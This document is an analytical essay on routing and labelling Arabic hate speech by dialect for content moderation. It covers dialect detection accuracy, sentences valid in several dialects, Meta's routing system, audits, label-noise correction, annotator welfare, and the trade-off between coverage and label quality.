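Scoring posts for dialectness first keeps at least 6,000 of them out of the dialect queues. Routing also prevents 270 wrong labels, and would prevent 480 if the software made no mistakes. Of the 210 wrong labels those mistakes add, 162 come from misidentified dialects and 48 from posts scored too low.

The assumed error rates are consistent with published results. *Arab Voices* (2026) checked dialectness scores for 90 transcripts of speech and found six that were too low. The best system in *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification* (Mekky, El Zeftawy and colleagues, 2026) can assign several dialects to a sentence. In a test on 120 sentences, about 71% of the dialects it assigned were correct, averaged over eight countries. On a larger test, its macro-F1 was 0.69, compared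 with 0.55 for the best earlier system.

Software that detects dialects can be worth using even if it is inaccurate. If annotators understand their own dialect better than others, routing posts by detected dialect beats random assignment whenever the software identifies a dialect correctly more often than a randomly chosen annotator speaks it. On a platform where half the annotators are Egyptian, the software must identify Egyptian posts correctly more than half the time. Much less accurate software would help with Yemeni posts if few annotators are Yemeni, provided that the company has hired some.

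Video needs software that recognises spoken dialects. *ELYADATA & LIA at NADI 2025* (2025) describes a system that won a 2025 competition with about 80% accuracy. Transcribing the speech first would be less accurate for some dialects than others, because the team's transcription software had a word error rate of 27% on Egyptian speech and 58% on Mauritanian.

### Sentences that fit several dialects

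Routing is harder to define when a sentence sounds natural in several countries. Keleg and colleagues (2025) used their 11-country survey of dialectal tweets to examine four common assumptions in Arabic language research.

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| A dialectal sentence usually fits only one region | 56% fitted more than one region, and only about 25% fitted a single country |
| Only short sentences fit several dialects | Many sentences of 16–25 words did too |
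| Certain words reveal a sentence's dialect | Of 60 sentences containing a supposedly Egyptian word, 36 were valid in Egyptian and 21 only in Egyptian |
| Speakers of different dialects give a sentence similar dialectness scores | On sentences valid in both countries, Moroccans' scores averaged 0.29 lower than Saudis' |

These results undermine systems that assign each sentence a single dialect. If a sentence fits two regions, the test data records one of them and the system may reasonably choose the other. Keleg and colleagues calculated the best accuracy such a system could expect on their data. In the formula, $P_n$ is the percentage of sentences that fit $n$ regions:

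$$\text{best expected accuracy} = \sum_{n=1}^{5} \frac{P_n}{n}$$

The shares were 44% for one region, 18% for two, 14% for three, and 12% each for four and five, which gives about 63%.

A system that never chose an unsuitable region would therefore appear wrong 37% of the time. A company using single labels would also waste its annotators' time. A sentence natural in Jordan, Syria and Palestine could go to free annotators from any of the three, but a single label might send it to the busiest group.

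The third result counts against one of Bergman and Diab's suggestions, to support routing with lists of words typical of each variety. Requiring that a tweet also come from Egypt made the Egyptian list reliable (all 20 matching tweets were valid), but the list then found only 7% of the valid Egyptian sentences. Location alone is a poor guide in some countries. Only 49% of the tweets that *NADI 2024* traced to Tunisia were valid in Tunisian Arabic.

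The fourth result makes it harder to choose a cut-off for the first step of routing. A score of 0.1 may mean something different for an Algerian post than for a Saudi one, because the score depends partly on who rated the training sentences.

Bergman and Diab would divide the queues into at least the six broad dialect groups, and further by country, age or gender where the context requires it. They admit there is no clear place to stop. Keleg and colleagues' data suggests that some divisions matter more than others. Of the 388 sentences valid in Yemen, only 11 were valid in no other region, so a separate Yemeni queue might look unnecessary. Maghrebi sentences overlapped less with the rest.

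But the annotators judged only whether someone from their country could have written a sentence, and didn't record what it meant. A short comment containing *zamel* could pass as both Moroccan and Yemeni but mean something different in each country. A system that routes comments by validity alone could send it to either country. Keleg and colleagues suggest studying whether sentences that get different dialectness scores in different regions also differ in meaning. If they do, the scores could help find false friends.

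### Meta's routing system

Meta's final update on the BSR review, published in December 2025, describes a system launched in November 2024 that detects the dialect of content and prioritises it for the moderators most likely to understand it. Meta says the system also adjusts to changes in demand, which matters in a crisis, when one dialect's queue may suddenly fill.

Meta says an internal assessment found that dialect routing would make moderation of "high severity content" more precise, but it does not say whether the system also handles less severe content. The update does not list the dialects, give the accuracy of the detection software or explain what happens when no suitable moderator is free. The word "prioritises" also allows for a post going to another moderator.

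Meta "expects" the system to reduce errors but publishes no error rates from before or after the launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether it works. In the same update, Meta decided to take no further action on a recommendation to track how much hateful content targets particular groups, which would have helped to show who benefits.

Routing posts to dialect-matched reviewers also matters less as people review fewer posts. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites an Axios report that AI already did half of Meta's content review in June 2026. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), summarising the Financial Times, reports that Meta aimed to have AI do more than 90% of moderation for certain content formats by the end of the year. Dialect-matched reviewers would still be valuable for appeals and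 for checking the AI's decisions.

### Catching mistakes

Because routing software makes surprising errors, Bergman and Diab recommend letting annotators skip or redirect posts outside their expertise, and recording these cases so that developers can improve the software. In the illustrative example, 1,080 posts went to speakers of the wrong dialect. If those annotators skipped half of them and native speakers of the right dialect labelled them instead, the number of wrong labels would fall from 710 to 629. But annotators would have to notice that a post is outside their expertise, and they have no reason to suspect this when they misread a false friend. Annotators paid by the post may also prefer to guess quickly.

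Audits are meant to catch the errors that remain. Bergman and Diab had several experts review the labels and settle disagreements. *Sada-ASR* (2026) describes a company's larger operation, in which more than 100 annotators transcribe Arabic speech. The company gives every annotator some of the same recordings so it can compare their work against a common standard. It also uses hidden duplicates to measure consistency, has reviewers check work continuously, and sends the hardest cases to experts. A hate speech project could copy this design, but native speakers of each dialect would need to provide the answers for its control posts.

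An audit by Abo Mokh and colleagues shows why each variety needs its own check. Professional translators put 250 mathematics problems into MSA and five dialects, and a second professional reviewed each variety. Native speakers then checked the results and corrected 4% of the Saudi translations and 49.6% of the MSA ones, so checking only the Saudi work would have missed the much higher error rate in MSA. Most of the mistakes came from misunderstood English, which supports another of Bergman and Diab's recommendations, that annotators who work from English instructions should be tested in English too.

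### Repairing labels afterwards

A company with a badly labelled dataset can try to repair it by training a model on it and treating any label the model has difficulty learning as suspect. Mekky and colleagues tried this on labels for which country's dialect a tweet was in. For each country, they first assumed that tweets from elsewhere were unacceptable in its dialect. They then recorded how often the model predicted each label during training, and asked one native speaker from each of six countries to check a sample.

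The method found many real errors but also missed many. For Egypt, all ten sampled tweets whose "unacceptable" label the model never favoured were acceptable. But across the six countries, 12 of the 60 sampled tweets whose "unacceptable" label the model always favoured were acceptable too, including two of the ten from Egypt. If the Egyptian share held for all the country's labels that the method did not flag, they would contain nearly 8,000 errors, more than twice the 3,046 labels it flagged. Ten tweets are too few for a reliable estimate, but the method can miss consistent mistakes because a model learns them easily.

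Most of the "acceptable" labels that the software flagged as suspect turned out to be right, so reversing them automatically would have added errors. Mekky and colleagues conclude that people still have to check the flagged labels.

Another approach estimates how often annotators make each kind of mistake and corrects for it. As before, let $a$ be the share of benign posts labelled hateful and $b$ the share of hateful posts labelled benign. A classifier trained on those labels gives a score $\tilde{p}$, and the true probability that the post is hateful is

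$$p = \frac{\tilde{p} - a}{1 - a - b}$$

Suppose a post in a badly labelled dialect scores 0.53. If $a$ is 0.30 and $b$ is 0.05 in that dialect, the true probability is about 0.35 and the post should stay up. If the company instead uses the average rates for all dialects, both 0.05, the estimate stays at 0.53 and the system flags the post.

The error rates $a$ and $b$ are hard to estimate without correct labels. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) estimates them using only software. The method treats examples as clean if their recorded label matches a model's prediction, estimates the error rates from a model trained on those examples, and gradually adjusts the labels. On six image and text datasets, it removed about a quarter of the errors on average. But if annotators consistently labelled a Yemeni song title as a slur, the model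 would predict the same label, and the method would treat the mistake as correct.

Both approaches therefore need a trusted sample from each dialect, chosen at random and labelled by qualified native speakers. With 200 benign posts from a dialect, a company could estimate an $a$ of 30% to within about six percentage points. Doing this for 18 countries, with three judgements per post, would cost about $550 at the rate *NADI 2024* paid, plus recruitment. Estimating $b$ is harder because hateful posts are rare. If 1% of posts are hateful, annotators would have to read about 20,000 random posts to find 200. If the errors are tied to particular words, the company also needs enough posts containing those words.

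### The people who do the labelling

Bergman and Diab recommend rest periods and psychological support for all annotators, and consider them especially important for Arabic speakers because post-traumatic stress is so common in the Arab world. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reports on moderators in Nairobi who say that reviewing posts for Meta damaged their mental health.

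Better matching could make this worse. A Syrian annotator in a Syrian queue will see more posts about the war in Syria than one who receives posts at random, and may recognise the places or people in them. If a company has only a few speakers of a dialect, each will also see more of the worst posts in that dialect. The work can also be physically dangerous. Bergman and Diab did not list the experts who helped them as authors, or name all of them in the acknowledgements, because of concerns for the experts' safety.

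Supporting annotators costs money and reduces the number of posts each person can label. It may improve accuracy, since exhausted people make mistakes, but annotators are owed support even if it doesn't.

### Narrow coverage or bad labels

All of this is expensive, and Bergman and Diab accept that many teams cannot afford it. They put quality before coverage and advise a team that cannot label a variety well to narrow the aims of its system and leave that variety out.

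Researchers can sensibly limit a dataset to the dialects they can label well. A collection of well-labelled Egyptian posts is more useful than a mixture with unknown errors, as long as they say what it covers. A platform, however, cannot leave out the people who speak other dialects. Yemenis will go on using Facebook whether or not Meta has good Yemeni labels, and some of them will receive threats. A classifier trained without Yemeni posts would still score the ones it receives. To stop it from acting on them, Meta would have to detect them with the same imperfect software that identifies dialects for routing.

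Leaving people without protection also harms them. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* found that 80% of hateful tweets from a single day in 2022 were still online five months later. The researchers simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and people review the highest-ranked ones. With the number of moderators the platform reported, Arabic remained "effectively unmoderated". A large reduction in exposure to hate required about 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic. At $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices, preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages studied would have cost 7.9% of the company's annual revenue.

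No classifier in the same study could reliably identify hateful tweets, but about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. A platform could use such a classifier to choose posts for human review without letting it remove anything. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 posts in a poorly labelled dialect are abusive, and that a weak classifier flags six of them along with 198 harmless ones. Automatic removal would take down the 198 harmless posts along with the six abusive ones. If native speakers reviewed all 204 posts instead, the harmless ones would stay up as long as the reviewers judged them correctly.

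This still leaves four abusive posts undetected, and a classifier trained on mislabelled posts may give a low rank to abuse it never learned to recognise. The study treated Arabic as one language, so it does not show how well the ranking works in any particular dialect. Users' reports would have to catch some of the abuse the ranking misses, which again requires reviewers who understand those reports. Bergman and Diab's advice is therefore a good reason to hold off on automatic removal in a dialect until its labels have passed an audit, but a much weaker reason to stop reviewing posts in that dialect altogether.
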